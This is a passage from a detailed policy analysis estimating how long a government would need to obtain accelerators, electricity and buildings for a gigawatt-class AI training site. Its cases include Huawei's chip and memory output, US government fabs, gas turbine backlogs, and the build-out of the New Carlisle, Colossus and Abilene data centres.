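| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
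| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would therefore be about 500,000 H100e, and the site would take almost two and a half years. Three-quarters of those chips would be the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts rather than for training. Its memory delivers data at less than half the speed of the H100's, so the chip would probably spend more of a training run waiting for data. With chips that use Chinese HBM alone, the site would take ten years at the 2026 rate. Epoch AI itself calls the amount of smuggled memory in these estimates "highly speculative".

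The memory shortage should ease. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will compete for that supply, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of it will fall from 75% to 65%. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make just under a million H100e in 2028. A gigawatt-class site by 2026 standards would still need more than a year of Huawei's production.

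By comparison, the processor dies for one site are a modest order. The site would need about 2.4 million Ascend 950-type chips, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. A standard wafer has room for around 140 such dies, so at a 50% yield the order would take about 70,000 wafers. VerWey counts 56 fabs worldwide that were built to start at least 100,000 wafers a month. A fab one-fifth that size, running an adequate process, could make the dies in under four months. SMIC has other customers and little spare capacity on its most advanced stable process, but expanding memory production would be the larger task for a state with SMIC's technology.

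Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030. Four or five weeks of that output would fill a site like those of 2026. China has spent decades building chip and packaging companies, so this estimate is weak evidence of what a country starting now could have by 2030.

### Slower chips in larger numbers

Huawei's chips are also individually slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B200 dates from late 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with a peak speed close to the B200's to ship in late 2028. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. SMIC's less dense process accounts for part of this gap, and Nvidia is also moving to larger packages and stacked processor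 dies.

Huawei's newest chip is weaker on paper than the one before. McGuire thinks this may mean that SMIC made few or none of the earlier chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cut each processor die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve SMIC's yield. Based on the phone-chip example above, that reduction would double the yield, from about 18% to 35%. The two explanations are compatible, since a design that worked with TSMC's yields may have been too wasteful for SMIC.

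Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators across 16 racks at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. A system due at the end of 2026 is meant to link 8,192. At that size the connections can't all run at full speed at once, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. A site with 2.4 million Ascends would also have about five times as many accelerators as one with Blackwells, so it would have more parts that can fail.

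Real performance may be lower than the specifications suggest. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, while its specifications imply about 76%. DeepSeek also failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, which shows that software problems can stop a project even when the chips are available.

But newer evidence suggests that Chinese teams are getting past this. Z.ai, a Beijing laboratory formerly called Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 and reportedly trained it entirely on Ascends. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the model topped the rankings of openly available models within a week. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that part of the burden of switching is the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips, and a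 state would have to do the same work.

### Horinger and the Z.ai gigawatt

The best-documented site with Chinese accelerators is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces its construction from satellite images. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was operating 20 months later, in June 2025. By August 2026, 34 months after clearing began, three buildings held an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Matching the computing capacity of an American gigawatt-class site would take about 15 times as many of these chips and about 2.5 GW of IT power.

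The next generation of chips may need even more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI projects that another building, due in early 2028 with Ascend 950 chips, will add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW. At that ratio, 1.2 million H100e would need about 4.4 GW. Huawei could install a better chip by then, but the projection suggests that a state can't count on newer domestic chips to reduce the number of power plants it must build.

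In July 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. This seems to contradict the picture of scarcity above. According to Tom's Hardware, which relayed the report, the person didn't give the location, cost or construction time. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) also cites people familiar with the matter who say the company has built the site. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Chang's request for comment. Bloomberg's and Chang's reports may rest on the same sources.

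Even if the reports are accurate, they describe the site's design capacity, which is the electrical load its buildings could supply and cool when full. Its installed compute depends on how many chips are running inside. The two can differ even at a mature site. For Horinger, Epoch AI uses a report that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are occupied. The share can be much lower at a new campus, because builders finish the power supply and halls before all the racks are installed.

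At Horinger's ratio, a full gigawatt of IT power would run about 480,000 H100e, or roughly 620,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is more than half of Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026, and Z.ai is only one of Huawei's many customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the AI chips ten Chinese companies had sold by early 2026 amounted to about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Filling the Z.ai site would take the equivalent of about half of those chips.

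Z.ai almost certainly had far less than that running in July. The same person told Bloomberg that the company has built or operates several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. With 910Cs, a cluster of 10,000 would use about 16 MW, so even ten would leave most of a gigawatt unused. The reports are still evidence that a Chinese company can get a very large site built while it waits for accelerators. A Chinese state project could probably do the same, but it would then have to wait for the memory makers to supply enough chips.

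All the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, which leaves out only a few small makers, would fill about three-quarters of a gigawatt-class site. These chips belong to many owners and don't share the same software. Buying American chips would be much faster if the United States allowed it. McGuire estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

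Beijing still seems determined to use domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that the government is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centers, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the technology. The plan would give Chinese chipmakers a reason to expand, but until they do, any state training site would compete with those data centers for the same accelerators.

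### Fabs that Washington ran or reserved

The US government has made its own chips before, on a much smaller scale. Around 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, opened a fab at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The agency wanted secure chips for its own equipment, and a contractor, National Semiconductor, ran the production line. This gave the NSA close control over who handled its designs.

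Keeping the fab modern was harder. Commercial chipmakers moved to a new process every two or three years and spread the cost of new equipment over millions of chips. The NSA needed only small batches, so each upgrade would have cost far more per chip. Its fab fell behind, and in the early 2000s the agency and the Defense Department turned to industry for advanced chips. An old process can be good enough for encryption equipment, but a training cluster with old chips needs more power and more buildings to do the same work.

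The Trusted Foundry programme, which began in 2004, paid IBM to keep part of its commercial production available under security controls. The government got modern chips without paying for a whole fab, but it couldn't make IBM stay in the business. In 2015, IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process because too few customers would have used it to cover the cost. The programme's original supplier was no longer competing to make the most advanced chips, and the government's orders were much too small to change that.

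Secure Enclave, the most recent attempt, reserves advanced production at Intel for defence and intelligence agencies. The government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it in September 2024 and took a stake of about 10% in the company the next year. Intel already had fabs, trained engineers and EUV machines, so the programme could start with a working industry. But the award is small compared with the cost of staying at the frontier. Intel's manufacturing division lost about $13 billion in 2024.

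Intel could supply a US government project with domestically made processor dies and advanced packaging. The government would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and an accelerator designed for Intel's process, which takes a skilled team two years or more to develop. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Asia, so even the United States would have to wait for new domestic memory plants if it could not rely on foreign production. It would also still depend on ASML, a Dutch company, to keep Intel's lithography machines running.

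## Supplying a gigawatt of electricity

A state that found a willing supplier could have its accelerators within one to two years of signing a contract, but electricity often takes longer. In the United States, building the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months, while the average wait for power is four years, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) relays a forecast that up to half of the world's data-center projects due in 2026 could be late, and attributes this partly to power constraints and shortages of grid equipment.

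### From IT power to generating capacity

The calculations below assume 1.3 GW of facility power, the middle of the range for a site with 1 GW of IT power. If all of it comes from the grid, the grid operator deals with power plant breakdowns, but a site that generates its own electricity has to own spare generating units to cover them.

Smaller turbines need less reserve capacity, though they burn more fuel for the same electricity. Suppose the plant must keep running if one turbine fails while another is under repair. Four 380 MW turbines can carry the load with two more in reserve, so the state has to buy about 2.3 GW of capacity. With 35 MW turbines, 38 can carry the load and a reserve of roughly 10% adds four, for a total of about 1.5 GW. Both totals rise in a hot climate because turbines produce less power in warm air.

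Real orders fall within this range. The developer Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, that will have 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Vantage has ordered more than 670 piston engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks energy and data-center projects. At the same ratio of generator capacity to IT power, a site with 1 GW of IT power would have about 1.8 GW of generators.

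### Why the load swings

The accelerators in a training run work in step. They all calculate at close to full power, then many wait while results cross the network, and their power use drops together. This can happen every few seconds. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports sudden swings of tens of megawatts. A gigawatt-class site has about 28 times as many chips as Meta's cluster, so its load could jump by hundreds of megawatts. It could also lose most of its load at once if the job crashed.

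Gas turbines can't follow changes this fast. When the load suddenly falls, the generator speeds up until the controls cut the fuel, and repeated jolts wear out the shaft. A large grid spreads the shock over hundreds of generators, but a plant that supplies only the training site has to absorb all of it.

Batteries can respond within milliseconds, charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. They need a high power rating but don't have to store much energy. Absorbing 500 MW for one second takes only about 140 kWh of storage, roughly the capacity of two electric cars. If turbines take ten minutes to catch up with a 500 MW rise, the batteries must supply about 40 MWh in the meantime. Operators can also smooth the load by having chips do useless calculations while they wait, but this wastes electricity.

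### Waiting for the grid

To get a grid connection, the state first asks the utility for a certain number of megawatts. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, it plans upgrades, orders transformers and circuit breakers, obtains regulatory approval and builds the lines and substation. Lovely counts all these steps in the four-year wait. In 2022 the wait was only 12 to 18 months, but projects have since become much larger, and grid operators have more requests than they can process. In Texas, requests from large users reached about 410 GW in April 2026, roughly five times the state's peak demand. Many of those projects will never be built, but the grid operator still has to sort through the requests.

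The four-year average probably overstates the wait for a state that can choose its location. Lovely takes it from the property company JLL and calls it a national average, but JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* applies the figure to "primary data center markets", where the queues are longest. Area Development reports that CBRE, another property company, puts the usual wait in core US markets at two to four years. In Northern Virginia, the largest market, even a 100 MW connection takes seven years. A training site doesn't have to be near its users, so a government can look for a place where the grid has spare capacity.

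Some of the wait is for equipment. A 1.3 GW site needs about six of the largest transformers, plus one or two spares, and several hundred smaller ones. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which the average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The wait for switchgear, which controls circuits and disconnects them when there is a fault, was 44 weeks.

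Waits for transformers may have lengthened since. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that high-capacity units could take up to four years, and Lovely gives two to four years. Suppliers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and HD Hyundai Electric. New American factories should help shorten waits from 2027, and Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production capacity 50% by 2030, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. But National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* notes that US manufacturers have only one domestic source of the special steel for transformer cores.

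One transformer broker told POWER that there was no shortage. He claimed that he could deliver a standard large transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, and that utilities missed such offers because they bought only from familiar suppliers. He has a commercial reason to say this, but a government that needs only seven or eight transformers and is willing to pay a high price could probably get them sooner than the average buyer.

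### A new gas plant

A state that builds its own gas plant joins a different queue, for turbines. The most efficient design is a combined-cycle plant, in which the hot exhaust from a gas turbine boils water to drive a steam turbine. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power supply more than 75% of the gas projects under construction, according to RMI, an energy research organisation.

GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). It expects to have at least 130 GW by the end of 2026. Mitsubishi Power quotes lead times of five years or more and is signing contracts for 2031 to 2034 (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

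Siemens Energy has the shortest wait of the three, at about three years. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, puts the company's backlog at 69 GW and its deliveries this year at 15 to 16 GW. Clearing the backlog at that pace would take more than four years, so the three-year wait may apply mainly to medium-sized turbines, for which the company has added factory capacity.

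As with accelerators, the state's order would be small compared with world production. Even 2.3 GW is about 2% of annual demand, and GE Vernova could fill an order of 1.5 to 2.3 GW with four to six weeks of output. But other customers have already reserved that output. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute wrote in March 2026 that a turbine ordered then would, on average, start operating in 2031. He thinks factories are the main constraint, especially the specialised work of casting and coating parts that must withstand extreme heat.

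Waits for gas turbines may shorten. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual output from 20 GW to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Smaller suppliers are also entering the market, including the Italian company Ansaldo Energia, which has returned to the United States, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). Four to six years to full power still seems a reasonable estimate for a decision made at the end of 2026.

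Small turbines and piston engines used to be the quick alternative. Noble gives a lead time of 18 to 36 months for small turbines. But by September, the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries was saying that its small and medium turbines were booked about five years ahead, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*. Data-center developers also buy aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, and GE Vernova sold 61 of them in one quarter.

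On-site generation also needs much of the same electrical equipment as a grid connection. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* concludes that going off-grid may avoid delays in permits or transmission but doesn't avoid equipment shortages. It ranks generating equipment as generally more vulnerable to disruption than transmission equipment.

### Reactors, and solar power with batteries

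Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the construction, but few closed reactors are suitable. Owners in the United States have chosen three to restart: Palisades in Michigan, a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Each can generate less than 0.9 GW, and customers have already signed up for their power. In September 2024, the owner of the Three Mile Island unit announced plans to restart it in 2028, and later moved the date up to 2027. Owners have to refurbish old turbines and transformers, obtain fuel, train operators and satisfy the nuclear regulator. Palisades missed its original target of restarting in late 2025.

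A new reactor takes much longer. The first new unit at Vogtle, in Georgia, took about ten years to build. South Korea's state-controlled power company KEPCO needed eight years to get its first reactor in the United Arab Emirates onto the grid, and Chinese builders usually take five or six. One large reactor can supply 1.1 to 1.4 GW, which is enough for the site, but the site needs another source when the reactor stops for refuelling.

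Solar power with batteries could be faster in a desert, because its builders don't have to wait for turbines. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW. It announced the project in January 2025 and plans to finish in 2027. A 1.3 GW version would need about 6.8 GW of panels and 25 GWh of batteries, on well over 100 square kilometres of land. The batteries could also smooth out swings in the training load.

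Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels and battery cells, so this option depends heavily on China. It also works less well outside deserts. In a place with cloudy winters, the state would have to install far more panels or keep a gas plant for the worst weeks, and the gas plant would again mean waiting for turbines.

### Rented turbines at Memphis and Southaven

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, got power quickly for Colossus 1 by renting generators. It took over a former appliance factory in Memphis and brought the generators in on trailers. They arrived in June 2024, and the first cluster was running in September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. By May 2025, the site also had 150 MW from the grid, and Cleanview believes a second substation has since raised this to 300 MW. The number of turbines at the site has fallen from a peak of 35 to 12.

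For Colossus 2, the company bought a warehouse in March 2025. By late August, it had installed about 200 MW of cooling, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). It put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power station, and ran lines across the state border. Cleanview counted 59 turbines there in satellite images from mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. The company had assembled them in 14 months without any grid power.

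That capacity leaves little or no reserve. Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power in November implies a facility load of at least 1.5 GW. The company may have added turbines after May, the chips may run below their rated power, or one of the estimates may be too high.

SpaceXAI also installed Tesla batteries, though Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 are inconsistent. It lists 168 units with 324 MW in May 2025, but later satellite images show 119, which it rates at about 120 MW. The second figure is lower partly because there are fewer units and partly because Cleanview assumed about half as much power per unit.

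A second customer couldn't easily copy this. In September 2025, SpaceXAI accounted for 67% of the 1,700 MW order book of its main rental partner, Solaris. Ontiveros and colleagues thought Solaris had only about 425 MW left to contract and expected SpaceXAI to take that too. In April 2026, SpaceX, which by then owned SpaceXAI, agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment. A state arriving later would have to take turbines from existing customers or search for them worldwide.

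The speed also depended on a disputed exemption from permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator treated the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers, which allowed the company to run them for up to a year without a permit. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over their pollution. When it later asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

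On 30 October, a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and allowed the case to proceed. The Justice Department had supported the company, arguing that its work was important to US military operations (Engadget, *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*). The court hasn't decided whether to order a shutdown while the case continues (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*).

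Renting a temporary supply let SpaceXAI start training while it waited in the same queues as everyone else for the permanent one it is now trying to build. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, but the company had installed none by mid-May. In August it said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. It has also ordered five large turbines, totaling 1.9 GW, from South Korea's Doosan Enerbility.

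### Abilene against New Carlisle

Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene site, applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant in 2024, and Texas approved it in six days. Crusoe then ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines. The first two buildings were operating 12 months after work began on their structures, faster than any other project that Cleanview has measured.

Problems with power and cooling equipment then took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but Cleanview reported that they were not online in June. Epoch AI estimated in April that four buildings were already operating, so outsiders disagree about how long the delay was. It probably lasted months rather than years, since Epoch AI's November estimate of 824 MW of IT power covers all eight buildings.

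Amazon's campus at New Carlisle relied on the grid. Work started there at about the same time as at Abilene, and Cleanview estimates that the site passed 1 GW in March 2026, with five times the capacity that Abilene had then. This shows that a well-chosen grid site can be faster than one with an on-site plant, but not that the grid is generally faster. New Carlisle was a place where the utility could supply that much power, and Abilene's cooling trouble and late buildings may have had nothing to do with its gas turbines.

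The on-site plant also costs more. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers with gas plants at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. At Noble's average price of $3,000 per kilowatt, 1.5 GW of turbines would cost $4.5 billion, only about half the difference. Building quickly may account for some of the rest. A government already spending $26 billion on servers and networking might accept the extra cost if it saved a year.

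The table compares the options for a state that decides at the end of 2026. The durations are rough estimates based on the cases above and on the assumption that the builders work on the halls at the same time.

| Source of about 1.3 GW | Time to full power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in a busy US market | 4 years or more | Utility upgrades and the queue |
| Grid with spare capacity nearby | About 2 years | Finding the location |
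| Rented turbines | 1 to 2 years | Few left to rent; air permits |
| New small turbines or engines | 2 to 5 years | Factory slots |
| Large gas plant | 4 to 6 years | Factory slots |
| Solar with batteries, in a desert | 2 to 3 years | Land; Chinese suppliers |
| Restarted reactors | 3 years or more | Very few candidates |
| New reactor | 6 to 10 years | Construction |

A state can therefore beat the four-year average by two years or more, but only if it finds spare grid capacity, suitable desert or turbines for sale. Some governments already own land with good grid connections, such as the sites of Cold War uranium enrichment plants in the United States. If the builders finish the halls one at a time, a state could also start with a partial supply, using 300 MW in the first year rather than waiting until the fourth for any power.

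### China's faster grid

The same site would add much less strain in China. Running continuously at 1.3 GW, it would use about 11 TWh a year. China's electricity consumption rose by more than 600 TWh in 2024, so the site would take less than 2% of one year's growth. For the United States, the Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* cites a forecast of 1.7% annual growth, which amounts to about 70 TWh a year. The site would take around a sixth of that.

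China added roughly 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. More than four-fifths of the Chinese total was wind and solar, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than a plant that can run all day. But China also started building more than 90 GW of coal plants that year, and its state-owned companies can usually finish a plant in two to three years.

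The difference is even larger for transmission lines. China's State Grid built a 3,300 km, 12 GW line from Xinjiang to eastern China in about three years. The developers of SunZia, a line of less than 900 km from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 but did not start construction until 2023. Permits and disputes over the route took up most of those 17 years, so a government with stronger control over land could save more time on them than by building faster.

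China's abundant electricity partly makes up for its less efficient chips. A site with Horinger's hardware would need 2.5 GW of IT power, or a little over 3 GW from the grid, but even that is less than 5% of the growth in Chinese electricity consumption in 2024. Obtaining the chips would delay a Chinese state project much longer than obtaining the power.

### Splitting the load between sites

A government could also divide the site into, say, five campuses with 200 MW of IT power each. Each campus would need a connection of about 260 MW, which more places can supply. There is some evidence from Memphis that smaller connections can be faster. Colossus 1 was getting 150 MW from the grid within a year of its first generators arriving. The same utility studied options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, and a year later the site still had no utility power. But the company hadn't submitted a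 final request by May 2025, so the utility isn't solely responsible for the delay.

To train one model across five campuses, engineers can put a full copy at each and give each copy different data. After every step, the campuses combine their changes to the model and continue from the same updated version. For a model with two trillion parameters, each campus sends a few terabytes of data per step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the transfer can overlap with the next calculation, this requires a few terabits a second, well within the capacity of one pair of modern optical fibres. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, so distance adds little delay.

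Google has trained models across several data centers since at least 2023, when it did so for Gemini Ultra. Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training", which implies that others were behind. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown with small models that campuses can exchange updates hundreds of times less often and still train well. This would make the links cheaper, but a government would take a risk by relying on the method for its first frontier model.

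Splitting the site doesn't reduce the electricity or accelerators needed, and it adds substations, security staff and stocks of spare parts. The slowest campus can also hold up the others. The state needs a team that can manage faults across several sites, and experts who can do this at even one are hard to find. Splitting saves no time in a region like Northern Virginia, where getting even 100 MW already takes seven years. Splitting the site makes most sense for a country with modest amounts of spare power in several places and a good fibre network, particularly if each campus can start work as soon as it is ready.

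### Public utilities and private turbines

Many governments already own a power company that they could use instead of a commercial one. The Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the US federal government, EDF to the French state and State Grid to the Chinese state. These organisations know how to plan connections, build lines and run power stations. A government could tell its utility to give the training site priority, or to keep an old coal plant open and use its output, though it may need emergency powers. Public ownership alone doesn't create spare capacity. Colossus 2 is in an area served by two public utilities, and it still ran on rented turbines.

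Equipment is harder to replace. Most large gas turbines come from three commercial companies. The Italian state controls another maker, Ansaldo Energia. China's three big turbine makers are also state-owned, but they have relied on foreign partners for their largest gas turbines. Russia's state-owned engine builders began work on a 110 MW turbine in the 1990s and had a version ready for series production only in the 2020s. SpaceX has started making turbine blades itself to speed up its supply, but a blade is only one part of the machine. Noble also warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly can cause problems with quality and component life.

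If no supplier would sell a state gas turbines, it could burn coal or gas in boilers to drive steam turbines, an older technology that more countries can make. It could also buy a reactor from a state-controlled builder in Russia, China, South Korea or France. China could make everything for a coal or solar plant at home. Most other countries would have to import transformers, batteries or turbines, but building a complete power station without the leading suppliers is still much easier than building a competitive AI accelerator without them.

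## Buildings, cooling and the people who build them

A government can build its data halls while it waits for accelerators and electricity. Amazon had seven buildings running on Indiana farmland 16 months after it began clearing the land, and most of a gigawatt running after a little over two years. But published construction times usually start when site work begins, and by then the owner may have spent a year securing land and power and ordering equipment.

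### From cleared land to a running hall

Crews first clear and level the land, and on wet ground they pump out water before burying pipes and cables. They pour foundations, put up a steel frame and add the roof. Then they install generators and cooling equipment outside, and pipes, cables and switchgear inside. Once the racks are in place, engineers test the power and cooling under load, a step called commissioning.

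On a large campus these stages overlap. In late September 2025, seven buildings at New Carlisle were running, crews were installing generators at the next eight, and two more were still under construction.

Companies rarely publish dates for each stage, so Epoch AI works them out from satellite images and permits. It counts construction as starting at the first visible clearing or building work. Low-resolution images, available about every three days in clear weather, show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper images are less frequent but show the fans on each cooling unit. Air-quality permits list generators, and building permits sometimes give a completion date.

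Satellite images can't show whether the racks under a roof are running. Epoch AI therefore assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time for the interior work, racks and network. If the power or cooling equipment is still missing by then, Epoch postpones the date until there is evidence of both. It also uses company statements and, occasionally, drone footage. At Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, infrared video from August 2026 showed hot roof vents on four buildings and cold ones on two others.

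Dating construction independently is useful because company announcements can be misleading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and finds inconsistencies. It also warns that sites look different around the world. In hot, dry countries, for example, the substation may be indoors.

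The 150-day lag looks closer to a minimum than an average. At New Carlisle, building 16 took about six months from finished roof to operation, and building 11 took more than seven. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives six months for the first building at a Google campus in Nebraska. Several of these dates are also estimates, so they don't support an exact figure well. A government planning its first site would be safer allowing six to nine months.

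### New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene

Amazon started clearing the northern part of its New Carlisle site in February 2024 and the southern part in June. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first seven buildings were running by 23 June 2025, with 398 MW of IT power. The site reached 626 MW in December, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October 2026, 32 months after clearing began. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Amazon added an average of 57 MW a month.

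Amazon got this speed by repeating a simple building many times and working on several at once. Weise and Metz report in *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* that it hired four general contractors to work simultaneously. A county official said that when steel started going up in one place, it would go up in another the next day. A government could copy this method if its procurement rules let it divide one project among several builders without years of separate tenders.

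DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a much shorter time for the same work. It says construction started in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Most of the difference is because it starts counting seven months after clearing began. Its end date is also about two months earlier than Epoch AI's, perhaps because the two sources count a building as running at different stages.

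The best-known record is Colossus 1 in Memphis. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI claims that it built the cluster in 122 days, after others told it to expect 24 months, and then doubled it in another 92. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* supports the first claim fairly well, with 131 days between the first work on site and 100,000 running chips. xAI's two periods add up to 214 days, but its own timeline puts the full 200,000 chips at 276 days after groundbreaking, so about two months fall outside both periods.

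The 122 days also produced much less than a gigawatt-class site. The first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW of IT power, and the company installed them in an existing factory building. It first used air-cooled chillers, then replaced them with cooling towers. During the change, in autumn 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the usable capacity fell from 340 MW to 268 MW for about seven weeks.

Colossus 2 is better evidence of what a company in a hurry can do at full scale, though it also began with an existing building. Epoch AI dates the first clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first cluster, with 239 MW, to about 19 October, 233 days later. According to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, SpaceX claims 91 days in its stock-market filing, so it must count from a much later point. The site grew to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, less than 16 months after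 clearing began.

At Abilene, Crusoe began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The first building was fully operational 16 months later. New Carlisle took the same time, but Abilene's first building provided only 103 MW. The second followed in December 2025, two more in about May 2026 and another two by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating in November 2026, bringing the site to 824 MW 29 months after clearing began. Cleanview's figure of 12 months for the first two buildings counts only from the start of work on their structures.

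Starting with an existing building therefore seems to save about eight months on the first few hundred megawatts. Many governments own disused factories, warehouses or hangars large enough for this. Reusing one saves less time on a full gigawatt, since SpaceXAI still had to add cooling and power equipment for every rack and is now putting up a third building.

### What happened before the clearing

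Amazon was talking to electricity companies about sites in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A utility suggested farmland in Indiana that had already been rezoned for industry. More than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May, and the company owned the land by early 2024. Counted from those first talks, New Carlisle took about three years to reach 910 MW, rather than 25 months.

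Abilene had a different head start, a 200 MW substation that only needed expanding. The substation dates from 2022, two years before Crusoe cleared the land. A government without one would have to order large transformers, which take an average of 128 weeks to arrive. To have them ready when the first hall opened, 16 months after clearing, it would have to order them about 13 months before clearing began.

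The developer QTS built a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, that Microsoft now rents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that the project was publicly unveiled in August 2022 and that QTS paid $154 million for 615 acres. Clearing started eight months after the unveiling, and the first two buildings were operating in October 2025, more than three years after the unveiling.

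The owners also had chips on order, or at least a good idea of when they would arrive. Amazon had been developing AI chips for almost a decade and designed the New Carlisle buildings to suit them. A state that builds its halls before choosing its accelerators may have to change the cooling and power distribution.

Some of this preparation would be easier for a government, which may already own suitable land and a utility. But it would still need a design, an environmental review and equipment orders, so it seems reasonable to allow six months to a year before clearing the site. Mistakes at this stage can interrupt construction later. Construction Review Online (2025) reports that Indiana's environmental regulator ordered a temporary halt at New Carlisle over unauthorized damage to wetlands.

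### How five forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would each pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026, 1 to 3.6 years after construction started. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch's later estimates, converted from IT power to facility power at Epoch's usual ratios.

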